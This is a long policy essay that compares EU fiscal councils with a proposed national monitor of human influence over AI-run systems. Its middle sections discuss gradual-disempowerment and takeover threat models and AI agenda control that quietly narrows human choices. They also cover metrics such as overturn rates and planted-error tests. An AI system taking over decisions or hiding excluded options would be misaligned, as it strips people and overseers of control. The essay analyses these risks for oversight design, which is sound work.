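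Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean (2020) come closest to a direct test in *An evaluation of IFIs impact on EU countries budget deficits*, the working paper behind their later article. They found that councils played a much more important role in countries that set theirs up before 2013. At first sight, this suggests that councils created under the EU mandate mattered less, since most of the legal deadlines fell at the end of 2013 or soon after.

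There are at least two other explanations. Older councils have had more time to build a reputation, and the data stop in 2019. A council that opened in 2014 had about five years to show an effect, and Slovenia's, whose first members took office in March 2017, had less than three. The date a council was founded is also a poor guide to why it was founded. Ireland and Portugal both count as early, although their lenders were involved in creating both councils. Capraru and colleagues may therefore have measured the end of a debt crisis as much as the value of local commitment.

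They also found that councils were linked to smaller deficits both inside and outside the euro area. States outside the euro had to meet only the looser requirements of the 2011 directive, so if their councils did about as well, the stricter regulation may have added little. Alternatively, the regression may reflect something other than what the councils do.

The results of Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis suggest the opposite, that a council may help most where it would not have been created without a mandate. They found that councils' ability to reduce procyclical policy mattered particularly in EU and euro-area countries, in countries with weak governance, and after the financial crisis. The mandate helped create or shape most councils in the EU after the crisis, and a country with weak governance seems the least likely to create a good watchdog voluntarily.

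Horvath found that councils with local roots tend to score better, but he did not test whether budgets improved. His finding fits the OECD principle he quotes, that foreign models "should not be artificially copied or imposed".

The test by date favours the older councils, while the test by region and period is more favourable to the newer ones. Neither groups councils by why they were created. A better study would separate councils that began as domestic initiatives from those required as loan conditions and those set up to meet an EU deadline, then compare the same number of early years for each. With about ten councils in a group, it would detect only large differences. Poland's council opened in 2026, long after the crisis loans and the first wave of fiscal rules, so its effect could be unusually easy to isolate, but Poland is only one country.

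These studies disagree, but I think the evidence on balance modestly favours councils in general. There is almost no evidence about the mandate.

### A year of Irish warnings

Ireland in 2026 provides one example of a council's work. In June an Irish Times editorial (2026) said that the council's arguments were familiar but the exposure in the public finances kept rising. On 25 August the council warned that overruns had repeatedly pushed spending above the plans announced on budget day, according to The Irish Times' *Spending watchdog warns Government over budget plan* (2026).

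Simon Harris, the finance minister and deputy prime minister, denied that the government ignored this advice. He welcomed the council's input but added that "they are not the Government", as The Irish Times' *Tánaiste says Government does not ‘ignore’ advice of State’s spending watchdog* (2026) reported. Four days later, the newspaper's column *Is it time to dissolve the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council?* (2026) described the council as "routinely ignored by Government" and put its cost at about €1 million a year.

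The October budget did not ease the council's concerns. The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026) reported the council's estimate that net spending would grow by 9% in 2026 if the overruns continued. The council also said the government planned to spend about €6 of every €7 it collected in corporation tax. Ireland gets much of that tax from a few foreign multinationals and could lose it quickly. Ireland relied on boom-time revenue in much the same way before 2008.

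On 2 December the council accused the government of "Jenga budgeting", after the game in which players pull blocks from a tower and stack them on top until it falls. It calculated that net spending had grown by an average of 10% a year since 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026). At that pace, spending rises by 46% in four years.

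Harris responded to a complaint about the council's influence by saying who has authority over the budget. He is right that elected ministers decide it, and a council whose advice they had to follow would be a different and less democratic institution. But the council had only asked the government to keep to its own spending plans, and the overruns continued.

The council's defenders reply that things would have been worse without it. The Irish Times' *What is the point of Ifac* (2026) reports the view that spending would probably have grown faster and the government would have cut more taxes. This could be true even though nobody can see it in the accounts. Suppose spending starts at €100 billion and would have grown by 11% a year without the council instead of 10%. After four years the difference is

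€100 billion × (1.11⁴ − 1.10⁴) = €5.4 billion a year,

which would repay the council's €1 million several thousand times over. The sum is easy, but nobody has shown that the missing percentage point exists. A government that overspends by 10% and a defender who says it might have been 11% can both be comfortable for years, so the defence needs a test that it could fail.

Dissolving the council would not be simple, either. EU law would still oblige Ireland to have an independent monitor, so it could give the work to another body but not end it. Hungary had no such obligation when it dismantled its first council, which, Horvath notes, had criticised government policy. The mandate's most dependable effect may be to keep a critic in place until a government or its voters want to listen.

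### What the councils reported in 2026

Other countries were in a similar position to Ireland. In a survey by the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions around the turn of the year, just over a quarter of councils thought their country was likely to respect its 2026 spending target in full. Only about half found current spending paths plausible. Many countries would need to use the permitted margin for error to comply.

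Councils were more pessimistic in the next survey, the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026). Those in nine of 27 countries thought it implausible that government debt would be falling by the end of the adjustment period. More than half judged their country's long-term finances unsustainable under current policy. For the first time in three years of tracking, every council had at least some concern about its government's fiscal stance, compliance with national and EU rules, and transparency.

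Several councils showed that debt would keep rising even if the government kept to its spending path. One possible cause is defence spending exempted under the escape clause. In a country with debt of 100% of GDP, nominal growth of 3% and a deficit of 2.5% of GDP, the debt ratio falls to 99.6%. If exempt defence spending adds another 1% of GDP to the deficit, the ratio rises to 100.6% without the government breaking any limit, so a council can correctly report both full compliance and rising debt.

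These surveys are weak evidence against councils because they have no comparison group. War, energy prices and defence needs would have strained budgets with or without councils, and a council that reports more problems may simply be monitoring well. The surveys do give reason to doubt that warnings are enough. The network itself concluded that the same pressures kept recurring without prompting the corrective action the rules were designed to trigger.

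### Influence through forecasts and debate

A council could improve budgets without winning a public argument. Ministries that expect a check may write more cautious forecasts, and opposition parties and journalists may ask better questions. Both effects are hard to detect, because the bad forecast is never published and ministers do not admit why they made a tax cut smaller.

There is decent evidence for the first step in the forecast argument. Beetsma and colleagues found that when growth is one point below forecast, the budget balance is about a quarter of a point of GDP worse than planned. So if a council removed half a point of optimism from the growth forecast, the balance would be about 0.13% of GDP closer to the plan. This would add to the 0.585% in their main result, since that regression holds growth surprises constant. An earlier study by Beetsma and different co-authors found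 that budget forecasts in the EU were more accurate where a council existed, and possibly less optimistic.

Good forecasts don't stop governments from spending windfalls, however. When nominal growth was one percentage point higher than forecast, revenue grew about 0.7 points faster than planned and spending about 0.4 points faster. Governments save part of an unexpected boom and spend the rest. The Irish council complains about this spending, which even an unbiased forecast would not prevent, because some years will always turn out better than expected.

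The media figures give some support to the argument that councils work by informing voters and public debate. Councils that handled the growth forecast and had high media impact were associated with budget results 0.53% of GDP better than planned, while the estimate for all councils that handled the forecast was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap heavily, and reporters may pay more attention to councils in countries where voters already care about deficits. In Horvath's surveys of 2015, councils rated the public's awareness of them at only 2.6 out of 5 and the frequency of government responses at 2.9, so their influence through public debate was probably limited in many countries.

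Stronger evidence would be possible, and some of it would be cheap:

- **Draft forecasts.** Italy's ministry sends its council a draft before publishing the final version. If every council released the drafts afterwards, researchers could measure how far ministries move towards the council's view. A ministry might inflate its draft in order to have something to concede, so the final forecast errors would have to improve too.
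- **Forecasts with and without a check.** Since 2013 euro states have needed independent approval for growth forecasts but not for revenue forecasts. If approval works, optimism should have fallen more in growth forecasts than in revenue forecasts within the same country. Comparing the two would remove a great deal of what makes one government more careful than another.
- **Specific warnings.** A council could name in advance the spending areas where it expects overruns. If its criticism has an effect, later overruns should shrink more in those areas than in others with a similar record.

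The Italian council's refusal in 2018 would not pass such a test, because the government gave way only once it also faced an EU procedure and pressure from bond markets. A better test will be possible in 2027, when, as Lane pointed out, many member states vote. He also has estimates of how budgets in 19 euro-area countries changed in the two years before each election since 2000. If councils help voters recognise a budget written for an election, governments should loosen their budgets less before elections where the council is well known than where few people have heard of it.

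## What a national monitor of human influence over AI-run systems would measure

A fiscal council can argue with a finance minister about the deficit because statisticians already measure it. A body that tracked how much influence people keep over AI-run systems would have no such figure, because there are no widely accepted metrics for the loss of that influence, as Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. What to measure depends on how people might lose their influence.

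### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of its subject, starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology needs people to believe it and pass it on. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70%.

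Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government's need for its citizens may protect them more than elections do. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The closest to an exception is a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its government has less need to tax its citizens, and so less reason to listen to them.

The next step in the argument is that AI can replace more than earlier machines did. Those machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI could take over most of those other tasks too, including decisions about whom to hire, where to invest and how to word a law. A company that insists on human approval for everything may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments compete in a similar way. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result, because each step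 can make sense to the manager or minister who takes it.

As institutions need people less, they are under less pressure to serve them. Suppose a hypothetical government collects €80 billion a year from people's wages and spending and €20 billion from the profits of automated firms. If it neglects its schools and people's taxable income falls by 10%, it loses €8 billion. Once AI does most of the work, and €20 billion comes from people and €80 billion from automated firms, the government loses only €2 billion from the same neglect.

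People could still vote, but ministers might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. An automated police force would also have no officers who could refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would keep people in the economy as consumers. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing influence, and in the worst case they could lose access to land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and even end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

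The early steps of this argument are much better supported than the last one. Plenty of historical evidence supports the claim that governments respond to the people they need. The claim that people will permanently lose influence worldwide holds only if AI replaces them in almost every role that gives them leverage and every attempt to resist fails.

### Owners, voters and slow organisations

People who own AI also own its profits, but ownership can be weak protection against losing power when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also does little for people who have only their wages. When the podcast host Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, why owning AI wasn't strong protection, Duvenaud said that trying to set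 up such protections was a great idea.

Another objection is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, which *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives as part of its answer to worries about disempowerment. The rentier-state comparison may be too gloomy, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) contains a mathematical reply. In its model, institutions protect people only while

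AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources people need.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people need 10% of all resources. If human help is worth 6% to the AI and it would lose 7% in a conflict, the total is 13% and the institutions survive. If the value of human help falls to 1%, the total is 8% and they don't. Increasing the AI's losses from conflict would restore the balance, but the outcome would then depend on whether the enforcer sided with people or with the AI. In the model, the AI wants those resources and doesn't care about people. Kulveit and colleagues don't need such a strong assumption. They expect people to lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks, because the owners are companies and states under competitive pressure.

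In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their view suggests that a ministry would need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle the resulting lawsuits. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

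This is a good reason to doubt short timetables. It is a weaker reason to doubt the direction of change, because competition can push people out of decisions slowly as well as quickly. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, a monitor becomes more useful, because yearly figures could reveal a change that took twenty years but would come too late for one that took six months.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher in Prague, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In these scenarios, he argues, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, form attachments to AI or turn against it, and fight over it, perhaps before the most capable systems exist. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation, but mostly to explain why they might fail. Jedlička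 shows that the path could branch or reverse, but not that resistance would succeed. A fair monitor would therefore also record what slows or reverses the loss of human influence, such as court rulings, strikes and systems that a government has withdrawn.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research institute RAND, borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and minimal if it needs every member to do so. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

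In a hypothetical committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. If AI systems take two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of people. If AI systems take three seats, they can carry a decision alone and the two remaining people cannot. A minimal coalition has three members in every case, so measuring only its size would not reveal the change.

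Few ministries are likely to give an AI system a vote, but they might let one choose the options people vote on, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. If software cuts a list of 40 possible hospital sites to three and five people then choose among them, all ten possible three-person majorities are still entirely human. Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that agenda control would be practically invisible, because nobody sees the excluded options.

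Imperial China had a version of the same problem. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how Tang emperors began sending urgent military orders through court eunuchs because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs started as messengers, but came to choose which reports the emperor saw first and therefore which problems he treated as urgent, even though he kept the formal right to decide.

A committee's voting rules are usually easy to find. To detect agenda control, a monitor would also need a record of every option the software dropped. Only the ministry or its supplier could provide that record, and they may not have kept one. Boudreaux suggests some simpler signs: how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision it handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

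The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Because an absolute monarchy fits that description too, a monitor would have to look at who is in the coalition, not just count coalitions, to distinguish rule by AI from rule by one person.

### A dashboard, an index and observatories

The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, together with recent news. Such a dashboard is cheap to run, but it depends on what companies and governments choose to publish. It can also mislead, because AI's influence can grow without people losing any. When a tenant uses AI to write a better court complaint, AI's role in the legal system grows, but so does the tenant's influence over the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish such cases from those where people lose influence as an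 open research question.

They also propose new indicators, some much easier to collect than others. One is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. Companies hold the necessary data, and statisticians would first have to agree on how to count AI's contribution when an engineer and a model write a program together. Another is the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, which only the companies could report. The complexity of legislation would be the easiest to collect, since parliaments publish their laws, but it may be the least informative. Tax law was complex long before AI, and a government could pass short, clear laws while leaving the details to software.

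News reports and counts of AI failures may miss mistakes that never become public. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable, more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu's explanation is that these administrations handle more of their mistakes internally, before the public can object, though they may simply make fewer. A monitor that relied on press reports might therefore give the highest ratings to the governments most able to keep errors quiet.

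In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a single index of how power is shifting among groups such as technology companies and civil society. The index is still a concept. Experts would decide what it includes through the Delphi method, in which they answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The index would need data on resources and on how one group gets another to comply, and companies hold much of that data.

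The result would depend heavily on the weights. Suppose companies' control over computing rises from 60 to 70 on an invented scale, while their influence over public debate falls from 60 to 45. With equal weights the index falls from 60 to 57.5, but if computing counts for 70% of the total, it rises to 62.5. Kim and colleagues themselves warn against reducing power to one number or to resources such as money.

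Their index also measures something other than human influence over AI-run systems, because it compares the power of human groups and organisations with one another. Such disparities are well worth measuring, but if a powerful company's managers left every decision to AI, the company would keep its power and the index might not change.

Observatories are institutions rather than indicators, and they resemble fiscal councils most closely. *Algorithms under scrutiny*, from the German internet research institute HIIG, describes them as independent bodies that record where AI is used and whom it affects. They can publish and criticise but have no legal authority. One of the best known, run by the OECD, tracks AI policies in 69 countries. Tracking policies is useful, but it only shows what governments have promised to do about AI. A country could have an excellent strategy even if nobody in its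 ministries overrules the software.

HIIG gives the example of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that disproportionately targeted poor and migrant neighbourhoods. A court eventually ruled that it violated human rights, the kind of resistance Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios. HIIG thinks an observatory could have spotted the problem years earlier. But it would have needed the data, so HIIG wants governments to require developers and users of AI to provide it. Without such a duty, the ministries that volunteer the most information would tend to look the worst.

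*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses real conversations with AI assistants on a large scale. In some, the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, and users apparently followed them word for word. Anthropic, the AI company that published a summary of the research, says the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is rising, though the reasons are unclear. Users tended to rate these conversations well at the time but badly if they seemed to have acted on the advice, so a satisfaction survey taken too early would miss the problem. The study covers individuals, not institutions, and a national body could repeat it only with data from the companies.

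### Illustration: who overturns a benefit decision?

A narrower measure might work better. Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 benefit claims a year (all figures here are invented). An AI system recommends a decision on each claim, and a caseworker can accept or overturn it. Caseworkers overturn 2,000 recommendations, or 2%. Two very different ministries could report the same rate.

| | Accurate system | Rubber-stamping |
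|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Wrong ones that staff overturn | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Correct ones that staff overturn | 200 | 200 |
| Overturn rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 90% | 15% |
| Wrong final decisions | 400 | 10,400 |

In the accurate ministry, people rarely intervene because they rarely need to. In the other, they sign almost everything, and more than 10,000 claimants get the wrong decision. The formula shows why the overturn rate can't separate the two:

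overturn rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct recommendations overturned.

The ministry knows only the left-hand side.

A monitor could draw 1,000 claims at random from each ministry and ask experienced caseworkers to decide them without seeing the AI's recommendations. If their decisions are reliable, they should disagree with the AI in about 20 cases in the accurate ministry and about 120 in the other, a difference too large to be due to chance. The monitor could also plant 200 wrong recommendations in each ministry, check how many the staff catch, and correct the rest before anybody loses money. The expected number caught would be 180 in the accurate ministry and 30 in the other. The test would have to run all year, because staff who know about it may read more carefully for a while.

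The panel would have to see the original documents, because a summary written by the same AI system might leave out something relevant. The ministry would also still need people who can decide a claim without the AI system. Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, and a ministry that can't assemble such a panel fails that check.

The overturn rate can rise while people lose influence. Suppose the ministry starts approving or refusing 90,000 claims automatically and sends only the 10,000 hardest to caseworkers, who overturn 1,000. The published rate rises from 2% to 10%, although people change half as many decisions as before. A monitor should therefore divide the number of overturned decisions by all claims, not just those a person saw. It should also measure how long caseworkers have for each claim. Someone who handles 100 claims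 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each.

If ministers made the rate a target and required staff to overturn 5% of recommendations, staff could meet the quota by changing payments by a few cents. None of these figures would show whether the benefit rules themselves were fair or who had really written them.

### How this compares with a deficit

| | Budget deficit | Overturned benefit decisions | Human influence in general |
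|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Yes | A ministry could write one | No |
| Regular official data | Yes, with checks by Eurostat | Possible from case records | No |
| Threshold | 3% of GDP | A minimum share of errors caught | None agreed |
| Forecast that someone can check | Yes, every budget contains one | Yes | Only for parts of it |

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for more research to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military systems alone. A definition is hard to settle partly because it depends on values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the question as whether people can preserve or restore "meaningful agency" as they delegate more, and somebody has to decide what counts as meaningful. One country might insist that a person decide every prison sentence but not care who sets the bus timetable.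 Measuring deficits also involves judgement, especially when economists adjust them for the business cycle, but governments at least agree on what they are trying to count.

Eurostat knows what official deficit figures should contain, even though the figures can be badly wrong, as Greece's were. Ministries already have to record benefit decisions to pay people, but they may not record what the AI recommended or how long the caseworker spent on each one. A supplier may also regard its logs as a trade secret. Fiscal councils have trouble getting data too, even though finance ministries have long compiled budgets.

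**Threshold.** Kulveit and colleagues would like to know the tipping points beyond which people can't recover their influence. Nobody knows where these are, but a monitor could begin without them, just as the EU limits public debt although economists don't agree on the right level. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Parliament could similarly require caseworkers to catch at least 80% of planted errors, which the rubber-stamping ministry would clearly fail to do. The 80% figure would be a political choice.

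A finance ministry that forecasts growth of 1.5% learns within about a year how wrong it was. The benefits ministry could likewise forecast that it will decide 30% of claims without human review next year and that staff will catch 85% of planted errors. If the results were 60% and 50%, the monitor could ask the minister to explain the differences. It may be too late to act by the time anyone can check a forecast that people will permanently lose control of their institutions. But the monitor could test some of the steps toward that loss, such as whether ministries that automate more also lose the staff who could take the work back.

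A national monitor could therefore start with a few public services that keep records of people's decisions, much as a fiscal council starts with next year's growth. This would test only part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and could easily miss people's loss of influence in companies, the media or the drafting of laws. Combining the results into one national score would give ministers a number to quote but hide which service's caseworkers had lost influence.

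## Whether an EU mandate could create national AI monitors

Any government could set up a monitor like this without an EU mandate. Most will probably be slow to do so, because they would be funding a body to find out how often their own ministries approve wrong decisions. The EU overcame a similar reluctance about fiscal councils by making them compulsory. It did so during a debt crisis, with a suitable treaty, a fixed budget calendar and plenty of economists to hire.

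No published proposal appears to call for an EU law requiring every state to have a body that tracks human influence over AI-run systems, though one could easily have been missed in so new a field. The closest proposal is from HIIG, which wants governments to fund independent AI observatories at arm's length, for instance through research councils, and to consult the observatories when making rules. It does not ask the EU to require one in each country. The comparison with fiscal councils and the design below are therefore untested inferences from the fiscal record.

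### What the fiscal mandate had in its favour

**Harm that crosses borders.** Governments accepted outside interest in their budgets because a neighbour's debts could raise their own borrowing costs within days. If a Portuguese ministry approves an AI system's wrong benefit decisions without checking them, the people harmed mostly live in Portugal. Some harm does reach other countries, since one supplier may sell the same flawed system to ministries in ten countries, and a minister who relies on software instead of their own judgment still votes on EU laws that bind other member states. But these effects are slow, and no market prices them daily.

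Governments find it easier to agree about dangerous AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could still overlook a country where safe software had taken over most official decisions.

The EU treaties require states to coordinate their economic policies and avoid excessive deficits, but they contain nothing similar about people's influence over AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's main law on AI, is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the single market work. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because it did too little for that market. A duty to publish a yearly report on human influence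 over AI could face the same objection, since the report would not remove any obstacle to trade.

The EU could instead use its power to legislate on statistics, which might get the figures collected but would not create an independent critic. Article 352 might allow the EU to create one, since it is a reserve power for pursuing treaty goals when the treaties don't provide the means, but using it requires every government's agreement. A lawyer could also argue for a broad reading of Article 114, which already supports a very wide law on AI.

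No lender is likely to make an AI monitor a condition of a rescue loan. The EU could withhold grants for digital public services from states without a monitor, but that would matter little to a state that pays for its own services. Economic concerns may even work against a mandate. Uuk cites New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness have slowed the EU's existing AI rules.

A critical report carries most weight when somebody needs it before going ahead, as a euro-area finance minister needs an endorsed forecast by 15 October. AI policy has no annual decision that must wait for an opinion. The simplest remedy may be to tie the monitor's opinion to the annual budget. When ministries ask parliament for money to buy and run AI systems, the law could require them to attach a forecast of how many decisions the systems will make without human review. The monitor would publish its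 opinion on that forecast before parliament votes.

Central banks, universities and finance ministries had been training economists for decades before the EU needed them for fiscal councils. AI specialists are scarcer and can earn more elsewhere. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to demand access to the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36. If 27 national monitors each hired only two AI specialists, they would need 54, more than that unit's entire staff.

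Much of the work would need other skills, though. Checking whether caseworkers catch wrong benefit decisions takes experienced caseworkers, a statistician and somebody who can read a software contract. Every country has such people, so a narrow monitor is more practical than one that tries to judge the models themselves.

A small body can learn from its peers and ask them for support. AI supervisors already have places to meet. On 16 November 2026, the chairs of the European AI Board and of a scientific panel took part in the second meeting of an advisory forum with members from business and civil society (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the AI Board consists of one representative from each member state, so it is unlikely to complain about governments, as the fiscal councils do through the network they run themselves.

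### Naming authorities under the AI Act

The closest existing test of such a mandate is the AI Act, the 2024 law that the July 2026 regulation amended. It required every member state to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market and can impose fines. A notifying authority approves the organisations that assess certain risky systems before they go on sale.

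The amended wording, in the European Commission's *Article 70*, requires authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety. Governments must review these resources every year and tell the Commission every two years whether they are adequate. The Commission passes this information to the AI Board, which may make recommendations. The schedule for fiscal councils is looser, with a Commission report every five years.

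However, Article 70 contains no explicit ban on taking instructions, no rule about who appoints an authority's leaders and no minimum budget. The authority can be a ministry. The consumer organisation BEUC raised the issue before the Act took effect, in its letter *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024). Hungary later gave the job to its Minister for Enterprise Development.

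Most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). In September 2025 the Irish government announced that Ireland was among the few states fully ready, with about 15 authorities (Euronews, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that nine states had both kinds of authority on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had partial or draft arrangements, and six had appointed no authority. The laws in three of the nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) took effect only after August 2025, so at most six of the 27 states can have met the deadline in full.

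Other counts from 2026 vary a good deal. In March, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) counted eight states on the Commission's public list of contact points. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment came out in late July, also names eight, three of which still await a final national decision. The Forum's list is too short, because it omits Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counts as complete.

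*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) is much fuller. This database, dated 1 September, lists 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and describes Bulgaria and Iceland as still undefined. It names central authorities for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, where the Future of Life Institute had found no formal appointment in June, so some of the 72 may have been chosen but not yet legally appointed. About two-thirds of the countries spread the work among existing regulators, much as many governments gave fiscal monitoring to an audit office or another established body.

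The Commission may take a state to court for being late in naming its authorities, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, but it can be slow to start. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Commission opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name all the authorities required by a law on deforestation. The deadline had been 30 December 2023, nearly three years earlier, and Bulgaria still lacked an authority only for rubber. With the same delay, the first letters about AI authorities would go out in June 2028.

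### How lateness helped to postpone the rules

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. The rules for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason the European Union gave was that national authorities had been created slowly, which had made compliance harder than expected, so governments that had not appointed any helped to justify the delay.

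Late technical standards were another cause. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Companies could reasonably complain about having to meet rules without standards to follow or an authority to ask.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the amendment weakens the Act and makes it normal to reopen protections that took years to negotiate. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a more limited change that left the core obligations alone, but notes that the EU turned the proposal into law in only about nine months. An AI monitor that depended on a similar law could lose some of its powers just as quickly, perhaps before it had published anything.

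The Omnibus also moved some supervision to Brussels. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national monitor interested in the assistants most people use would often find the relevant supervisor in another country.

### The bodies that protect fundamental rights

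Article 77 of the AI Act gave member states the easier task of listing, by 2 November 2024, the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. All 27 states had done so by June 2026. The Commission's list has one body each for Hungary and Latvia, and 20 each for Belgium, Germany and Spain.

The earlier deadline may explain part of the contrast with Article 70, but Article 77 was also easier to satisfy, because a government could list bodies it already had. A mandate for AI monitors would be more like Article 70, which often required a bill, a budget and a decision about which ministry would lose responsibilities to another.

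The Omnibus also changed how the listed bodies get information. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* prints the old and new versions. Under the old version, a rights body could request documents on high-risk systems directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must ask that authority, which must obtain the documents from the company or user if necessary, "without undue delay". The new right is less direct but broader, because it covers information as well as documents and no longer mentions only high-risk systems. Where the market surveillance authority is a minister, a rights body investigating the government's use of AI has to go through a member of that government.

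In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) wanted changes to ensure that such bodies could promptly obtain, understand and use the documents. An equality body with no engineers may receive model documentation on time and still be unable to understand it.

### Checking products and tracking society

Even if every state had named excellent market surveillance authorities on time, their job would mostly differ from that of a national AI monitor. These authorities check whether particular systems meet the law's requirements, and they have far stronger tools than a fiscal council, including access to data sets and source code. But a country can move from human to automated government through a series of systems that each comply, so checking systems individually could miss the overall change.

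Suppose a state runs 40 services and buys one AI system for each over ten years. Every system is accurate, documented and lawful. The ministries gradually cut the staff who could decide cases without AI, until only four services could go back to human decisions. An inspector who visited all 40 might find no breach. The change would show up only if somebody regularly asked whether each service could still go back to human decisions and compared the answers over time.

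The AI Act touches on human influence by requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. This requirement is a condition for using a product, and it does not cover how many decisions people still make across a government. The Omnibus also postponed it.

### Data protection and equality bodies

Data protection authorities show that EU law can require real independence. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 requires "complete independence", forbids the authorities to take instructions, and gives each one its own staff and a separate public budget. The Court of Justice had already enforced independence under an earlier directive, ruling against Germany in 2010, Austria in 2012 and Hungary in 2014. Austria had tied its authority too closely to the chancellor's office, and Hungary had ended its commissioner's term early. The EU treaties also require independent supervision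 of data protection, so an ordinary amending law cannot remove that requirement.

Court victories do not guarantee these authorities the money for staff, however. HIIG describes them as often short of resources, politically constrained, and inclined to react to problems instead of anticipating them. They might also resent a new AI monitor. When the Omnibus was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked for a clear role for the national authorities in supervising AI, according to a summary on Mondaq.

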